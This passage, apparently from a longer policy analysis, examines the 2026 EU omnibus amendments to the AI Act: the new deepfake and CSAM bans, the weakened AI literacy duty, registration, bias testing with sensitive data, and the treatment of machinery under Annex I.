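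Finland's concern was reasonable given how late the law appeared, but the ban probably caused little of the delay, because both institutions soon wanted it. The member states' ambassadors endorsed a text containing it on 13 March, according to MLex's *Common position on AI Act changes endorsed by EU countries* (2026). Five days later, Parliament's committees backed a ban on "nudification" tools, according to Agence Europe's *Report on revision of Artificial Intelligence Act largely adopted*.

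The final law contains two bans. One covers AI systems that, without explicit consent, generate or alter realistic material showing an identifiable person's intimate parts or showing that person in sexually explicit activity. The other covers child sexual abuse material, with exceptions for lawful work such as police investigations and safety testing.

A provider breaks the law if it offers a system intended to make such material. It also breaks the law if users can foreseeably and repeatedly get such material from its system without significant technical modification, and it has not taken reasonable and adequate measures to prevent this and to correct misuse. Such measures can include filters, refusal training and monitoring for abuse. A deployer breaks the law only if it uses a system for the purpose of making the material. A design agency that uses a badly protected image generator for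 advertisements is therefore not liable for the provider's failure.

The second test for providers matters most, because general chatbots and image generators are rarely intended for abuse. It is also harder to apply. A provider need not prevent every misuse, but its safeguards must match the state of the art and demonstrably work. Developers who publish their models openly have less control over them, and the recitals allow authorities to take this into account. The original provider of such a model is not liable under this test if someone has to modify the model substantially before it produces the material.

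The bans have two notable limits. The Act's definition of a deployer excludes private use, so a teenager who makes a fake nude of a classmate at home falls under criminal law, not Article 5. The ban on non-consensual images also excludes partly nude pictures that do not reveal intimate parts. Many of the Grok images showed women in bikinis, and a provider could still let users make those without breaking this ban, although other laws may apply.

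Both bans took effect on 2 December 2026, and Cooley notes that systems already on the market are not exempt. The AI Office is responsible for enforcing the bans for Grok, because xAI developed both the chatbot and its model and the chatbot is built into X. The bans clearly change the Act's substance by making it stricter, and the omnibus did not narrow any of the older bans.

### AI literacy

The original Article 4 required providers and deployers to take measures to ensure, "to their best extent", a sufficient level of AI literacy among their staff. The Commission wanted to remove this duty from companies altogether, and the Council at first followed it:

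| Version | Duty on companies | Role of the Commission and member states |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 text | Take measures to ensure that staff know enough about AI, as far as possible | None in Article 4 |
| Commission's proposal, November 2025 | None | Encourage companies to ensure literacy |
| Council draft, February 2026 | None | Encourage companies, with common objectives recommended by the European AI Board |
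| Final law | Take measures to support the development of staff's AI literacy | Support companies, including with practical examples |

Estonia objected to the Council draft, arguing in its comments to the Council of the EU that AI literacy helps companies compete and matters in every job. It said public authorities should help companies, especially small ones, rather than take over their duty, and that the help could vary with a company's needs. This was a good answer to the Commission's complaint that one rule could not suit everyone. The final text agreed by Parliament and Council is close to Estonia's position.

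The new duty is weaker than the old one, but by less than the change from "ensure" to "support" suggests, because the original already required only best efforts. The final law drops the "sufficient level" against which an authority could have measured the results, and adds that companies need not guarantee any particular level for any individual. An authority can still object if a company does nothing, or if its training ignores what the staff already know and how they use AI, but it will find it harder to object that the training did not work. A stricter rule will apply to high-risk uses from December 2027, when deployers must assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence and training.

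The compromise also undermines the Commission's savings estimate, whose largest item assumed that companies would no longer have an AI literacy duty. They still have one, so they will save only what the softer wording lets them cut.

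## Changes to the high-risk rules: registration, sensitive data and machinery

Besides postponing the high-risk rules, the omnibus shortened the registration of exempted systems, allowed more companies to use sensitive data to look for bias, and replaced the Act's requirements for machinery with rules in product law. Parliament and Council agreed early on registration, but their dispute over machinery and other products held up the whole omnibus.

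### Registering a hiring tool

Hiring is an Annex III use, so a program that puts CVs into a single layout for recruiters to compare is high-risk unless its provider relies on an exemption in Article 6(3), such as the one for narrow procedural tasks. The provider cannot rely on an exemption if the program profiles applicants, for instance by predicting from their personal data how well they would do the job.

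The three versions of the law differ in what the provider must then do:

| Provider's duty | 2024 text | Commission's proposal | Final law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document its judgement and show it to authorities on request | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Enter its own details and the program's name, purpose and market status in the EU database | Yes | No | Yes |
| State there which exemption it relies on | Yes | No | Yes |
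| Summarise there why the exemption applies | Yes | No | No |
| List there the member states where the program is available | Yes | No | No |

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), in which the national data protection authorities sit, and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) opposed the Commission's version. Their *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 1/2026* (2026) argues that registration tells the public why a provider considers its system harmless and lets an employer check this before buying. A provider that has to defend its judgement publicly also risks its reputation if it is wrong. EDPB and EDPS (2026) warned in a press release that without registration, providers would have a reason to claim exemptions wrongly and escape scrutiny. They also considered the savings marginal, according to Reed Smith's *EDPB EDPS issue Joint Opinion on the EU Digital Omnibus on AI*, and the Commission's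 own estimate of €100 per company supports this.

According to the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII* (2026), the Council's presidency circulated a draft three days after the authorities adopted their opinion. The draft restored registration without the last two items in the table, and this version became law. It keeps what an authority needs to decide which providers to check but drops the reasons, which were the most useful part for everyone else. An authority can still demand the full documentation, but an employer or a rejected applicant will see only that the provider considers the program's work a narrow procedural task.

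### The campaign against reopening the Act

Many campaigners, including the digital rights groups EDRi and Access Now and the consumer organisation BEUC, did not want lawmakers to reopen the Act at all. *“Simplifying” European AI Regulation* (Hacker, Kilian and Costas, 2025) records some of the reasons. It draws on 15 interviews and a workshop with companies and civil society groups, held in September and October 2025, shortly before the Commission published its proposal.

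Michael Kolain of the Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie, a German digital rights group, said that nobody yet knew how the Act would work in practice. He wanted authorities to enforce it first and lawmakers to adjust it later, and he feared that a new negotiation would favour groups with great lobbying power. Jürgen Bering of the Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte, which litigates for civil rights, said that he would welcome a review in other circumstances, but that simplification was often a pretext for removing protections. Some groups also worried that the EU would use the Act as a bargaining tool with the United States. If companies needed relief, these groups preferred a narrower measure, such as a temporary moratorium for SMEs.

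These groups were also dissatisfied with the 2024 text. They wanted stricter limits on police use of face recognition on recorded footage, and stronger assessments of how high-risk systems affect fundamental rights. One group thought the exemptions from high-risk status sounded like "a loophole to opt out". So they opposed reopening the Act partly because they expected to lose more than they gained.

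The outcome only partly confirms that expectation. Lawmakers restored registration and banned sexual deepfakes, but they also weakened the literacy duty and did nothing about recorded footage. Several interviewees wanted practical instructions more than new legislation, so the dispute was not only between campaigners and companies. Hacker and colleagues chose participants to cover a range of views, so the interviews cannot show how common each view was.

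### Using sensitive data to find bias

EU data protection law generally forbids companies to process data on ethnicity, health, religion and similar matters. This makes it difficult to test for discrimination. A provider that does not know which applicants belong to an ethnic minority cannot easily find out whether its hiring program rejects them more often. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance, which represents small technology companies, told Hacker and colleagues that such companies might be unable to prove their systems were fair even when they wanted to.

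The 2024 Act made an exception for providers of high-risk systems, but only where using sensitive data was "strictly necessary" to detect and correct bias. The provider must first establish that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. It must then protect the sensitive data, for example by replacing names with codes, restrict access to it, keep it from other parties and delete it once the bias is corrected. It must also record why it had no alternative.

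The Commission proposed extending this permission to all AI systems and models and lowering the test to "necessary" for providers of high-risk systems and "necessary and proportionate" for everyone else. The safeguards limited the effect, but the weaker wording would have made it easier for a company to justify using ethnicity data as the most practical option.

The EDPB and EDPS supported the extension in principle. They reasoned that no list of high-risk systems can be complete, and that uncorrected bias may harm more people than testing for it. But they wanted the strict test restored for every company. For systems outside the high-risk category, they wanted to allow sensitive data to be used only where bias could do serious enough harm. They also asked for examples, because the Commission had given none.

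The regulators got most of this. The Council's presidency restored strict necessity and said it was following their opinion, and Finland supported the new wording in its comments. The final law applies the strict test and the same safeguards to everyone. It covers only biases likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination. It gives the example of tools that score applications for public permits or licences. The threshold is still lower than the regulators requested, since a bias can affect a fundamental right without doing serious harm.

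Lawmakers also fixed a timing problem. Hacker and colleagues pointed out that under the 2024 text, developers could use sensitive data only from the day they had to comply, which was too late to prepare. The new permission has applied since July 2026, sixteen months before the rules for Annex III systems begin. It changes the Act's substance and probably improves protection, if companies use it. The Act does not require anyone to look for bias in systems outside the high-risk category.

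### Machinery and the two sections of Annex I

Annex I lists product laws in two sections. Suppose a manufacturer sells an industrial press with a camera system that uses machine learning to recognise a worker's hand and stop the press. The camera system is a safety component, so it is high-risk if one of these laws requires an outside body to assess the press.

The 2024 text placed machinery in Section A, where the AI Act's requirements apply directly to the system and the manufacturer must follow them alongside the EU's Machinery Regulation. In Section B, which also covers aviation, hardly any of the AI Act applies directly. Instead, the Commission writes corresponding requirements into the product law, which the manufacturer follows.

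Germany's government and its main industry federation, the BDI, wanted products moved to Section B. Hacker and colleagues also argued for the move, in more detail. They said the Machinery Regulation already deals with the risks of industrial AI, and a manufacturer subject to both laws may face conflicting standards without knowing which takes priority. They found similar problems with medical devices. The AI Act requires appropriate "accuracy", which can be a misleading measure in medicine, whereas the law on medical devices requires clinical evidence that the benefits outweigh the risks. The head of compliance at Tiplu, a health software company, said human oversight was the only really new requirement in the Act.

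That last claim is too broad to rest on one company's experience. In the final law's recitals, lawmakers say that the Act deals with risks specific to AI, such as bias, unpredictable behaviour and attacks on the system, and complements product law "without duplicating" it. The 2024 text already let manufacturers combine the risk management, documentation and quality management required by the AI Act and product law. Moving products to Section B is also risky, because their AI requirements then depend on someone updating each product law in time. Civil society groups accepted that the EU should coordinate the AI Act with product law, but saw that coordination as a later step.

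Lawmakers moved only machinery out of Section A, leaving the other eleven laws there, including those on medical devices, toys and lifts. They justified this by citing "the specific nature of machinery" and possible overlaps, which does not explain why machinery differs from lifts, for example.

The Commission must now add AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation through delegated acts, rules that it adopts itself but that Parliament or the Council can block. These acts must reflect the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, such as those on data, documentation, human oversight and accuracy, along with its rules on quality management, keeping logs, monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents. They must apply by 2 August 2028, when the rules for other Annex I systems start. Until separate standards for AI in machinery exist, manufacturers can rely on those written for the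 AI Act.

On paper, the manufacturer of the press will face much the same requirements as before, but the factory that uses it may face fewer. The list of provisions that the Commission must carry over does not include the article that requires deployers to assign trained people to oversee high-risk systems. Workplace safety law still applies, but lawmakers wrote it for work equipment in general.

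The omnibus also has no fallback if the Commission is late. Hacker and colleagues had proposed that a product law should return to Section A if it had no AI requirements by August 2028, but lawmakers did not adopt this safeguard. A delay or a veto would therefore leave the press subject to the general machinery rules but to neither set of AI requirements. A delay is a real possibility, because the Commission has already missed its deadline for guidelines on which systems are high-risk.

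Lawmakers chose a more cautious solution for products still in Section A. By August 2027, the Commission must specify where manufacturers can skip particular AI Act requirements because product law protects people at least as well. It must not lower the overall level of protection.

### A narrower "safety component"

Lawmakers also narrowed the definition of a safety component, which helps determine whether AI in a product is high-risk. A component now has a safety function only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. Software that merely saves energy, adds convenience or checks the quality of finished goods does not qualify.

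The effect is limited because a system still counts as a safety component if its failure would endanger health and safety. Software that adjusts the speed of the press is a safety component, whatever its provider intended, if a failure could make the press close unexpectedly. Under a separate change that goes further, a product's AI is no longer high-risk under Annex I if the product needs outside assessment only for reasons unrelated to health and safety, such as possible radio interference.

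### How the deal came about

The Council agreed its position on 13 March 2026, and Parliament adopted its amendments on 26 March (European Parliament, 2026). The two positions were already close. *Parliament's emerging position on the Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026) compares the Council's text with the report that Parliament's committees adopted on 18 March. Both included fixed dates for the high-risk rules, shorter registration and a ban on sexual deepfakes. But the committees also wanted lighter rules for AI in products already covered by sectoral law, while the Council largely kept to the Commission's proposal, which left machinery in Section A.

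This became the main obstacle in the trilogue, the negotiation in which Parliament, Council and Commission settle a final text. Negotiators had expected a deal in late April, according to a briefing on Mondaq, a legal information site, but disagreements over Annex I delayed it until 7 May.

By then the negotiators had less than three months before the high-risk rules for Annex III systems were originally due to apply. Failure to agree would have hurt companies counting on the delay and embarrassed Parliament and the Council, which had already endorsed the new dates. The deadline probably encouraged the negotiators to accept a partial solution. Those who wanted a sectoral approach got it for machinery, and the Commission got another year to decide how much relief to give other products. The deadline also left little time to examine how the change would affect factories that use the machinery.

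Parliament approved the law on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, the European Parliament reported. Its two lead negotiators were Arba Kokalari of the centre-right European People's Party and Michael McNamara of the liberal group Renew. MEPs had made early threats to reject the digital package, but few voted against the AI law. More than a quarter of those voting abstained, which was an obvious choice for an MEP who disliked the weaker obligations but wanted the deepfake ban or did not want to be responsible for missing the August deadline. The Council approved the law on 29 June.

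### Demands that outlived the deal

The omnibus met only part of the demand for sector-specific rules. Hacker and colleagues had also wanted to move medical devices to Section B, and to take credit scoring and insurance out of Annex III in return for updated financial rules. The online bank N26 told them that the AI Act's conformity assessment overlapped by about 90% with one set of German banking rules. In its February comments, Ireland had asked for consultation with banks if they could not meet their deadline, and for a clearer definition of a financial institution. Lawmakers left credit scoring and insurance in Annex III.

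Hacker and colleagues accepted that AI poses serious risks in hiring and other areas of work, but argued that workplace AI needed its own directive, negotiated with employers and unions. The Act rests on the EU's power to regulate the internal market, which does not cover employees' rights, so they thought some of its protections for workers were open to legal challenge. They wanted the current rules to stay until such a directive existed. Removing hiring from Annex III before then would leave applicants with less protection for years.

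One of their complaints did lead to a change. Small companies that build a high-risk system on someone else's general-purpose model had struggled to get the information they needed to comply. The final law expressly includes suppliers of AI models among those that must agree in writing what information and technical access they will provide. Authorities can fine companies that break this rule.

The remaining demands can return in the digital fitness check, a review of how the EU's digital laws work together, which the Commission mentioned in its proposal. Manufacturers have an earlier opportunity, because the Commission must decide by August 2027 which AI Act requirements they can skip. It must also publish guidelines by then on combining the AI Act with product law, and ask for standards that cover both. A small legal technology company had asked Hacker and colleagues for something similar,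 a table showing when meeting one law's requirement also satisfies another's. Exemptions will be harder for manufacturers to win than a move to Section B, because the Commission has to find equivalent protection for each requirement it lifts, and Parliament or the Council can veto the result.
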